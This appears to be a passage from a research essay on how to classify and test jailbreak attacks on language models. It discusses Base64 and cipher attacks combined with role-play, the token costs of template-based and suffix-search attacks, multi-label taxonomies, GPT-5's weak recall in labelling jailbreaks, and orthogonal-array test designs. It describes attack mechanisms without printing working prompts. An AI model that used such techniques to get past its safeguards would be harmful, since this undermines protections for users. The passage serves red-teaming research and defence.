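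Sometimes no part is dominant. In the Base64 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered far more requests when both the request and the reply were encoded than when only one was, so removing either encoding removed most of the effect. The dominant part can also differ between models. If an attacker wrote a role-play in cipher, the cipher might account for most of the attack's success on a model that can decode it and make the attack useless on one that can't. The same prompt would then need different labels for different models.

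A second reply is to ignore the search method and classify only the finished prompt, as Iyer and colleagues do. This rule would settle the dispute over GCG, and a reader could apply it without knowing how the attacker found the prompt. It wouldn't settle how to classify combined attacks, because a finished prompt can be both a role-play and a cipher.

The rule also discards information about how many tokens an attack uses. Xu and colleagues measured this for attacks on Llama 3 8B. CodeAttacker, which fills in a fixed template, used about 900 tokens, while LAA, which searches for a suffix, used about 444,000. A limit on the number of queries might stop LAA if the attacker has to search on the protected model, but it would hardly affect CodeAttacker. A defender who sees only the finished prompts can't tell which attacks such a limit would stop.

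The remaining option is to allow several labels per attack. HiddenLayer's taxonomy has separate layers of labels for techniques and objectives. Giarrusso and colleagues allow any number of techniques per conversation. With five axes of four values each, researchers could define 20 values instead of 1,024 classes and still record every combination.

This makes reliable labelling harder. If two annotators agree 90% of the time on each of five axes, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Automated labelling may be much worse. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in 91 successful jailbreaks. On average it found 22% of the families the researchers had recorded, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. For the more specific second-level techniques, the figures were 14% and 20%.

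These figures are low, but some of the mismatches may not be GPT-5's errors, because the researchers' own labels may be debatable. The score also doesn't penalise extra labels, so a model that listed every family would score 100%. The taxonomy was more useful for the simpler task of detecting whether the user was attempting a jailbreak at all. GPT-5 recognised 66% of the 91 conversations as attempts without the taxonomy and 78% with it. But all 91 were jailbreaks, so the test can't show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 flag more harmless conversations.

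Giving an attack several labels also makes it harder to explain why it succeeded. If a role-play prompt written in cipher works, the success counts under both labels, even if one of the techniques contributed nothing. To find out, researchers have to test the role-play and the cipher separately, which the dominant-mechanism rule also requires. But keeping several labels lets them postpone that test without discarding the information they would need for it.

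Testing all 1,024 combinations would take a lot of work, but testers can look for combinations that matter with far fewer tests. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. Each test fixes a value on every axis, so it covers ten of these. An orthogonal array, a standard experimental design, covers all 160 in 16 tests. It would miss attacks that work only when three or more particular properties occur together, and testers would need to adjust it for combinations that are impossible. Each of the 16 tests would also need enough attempts to give a stable success rate.
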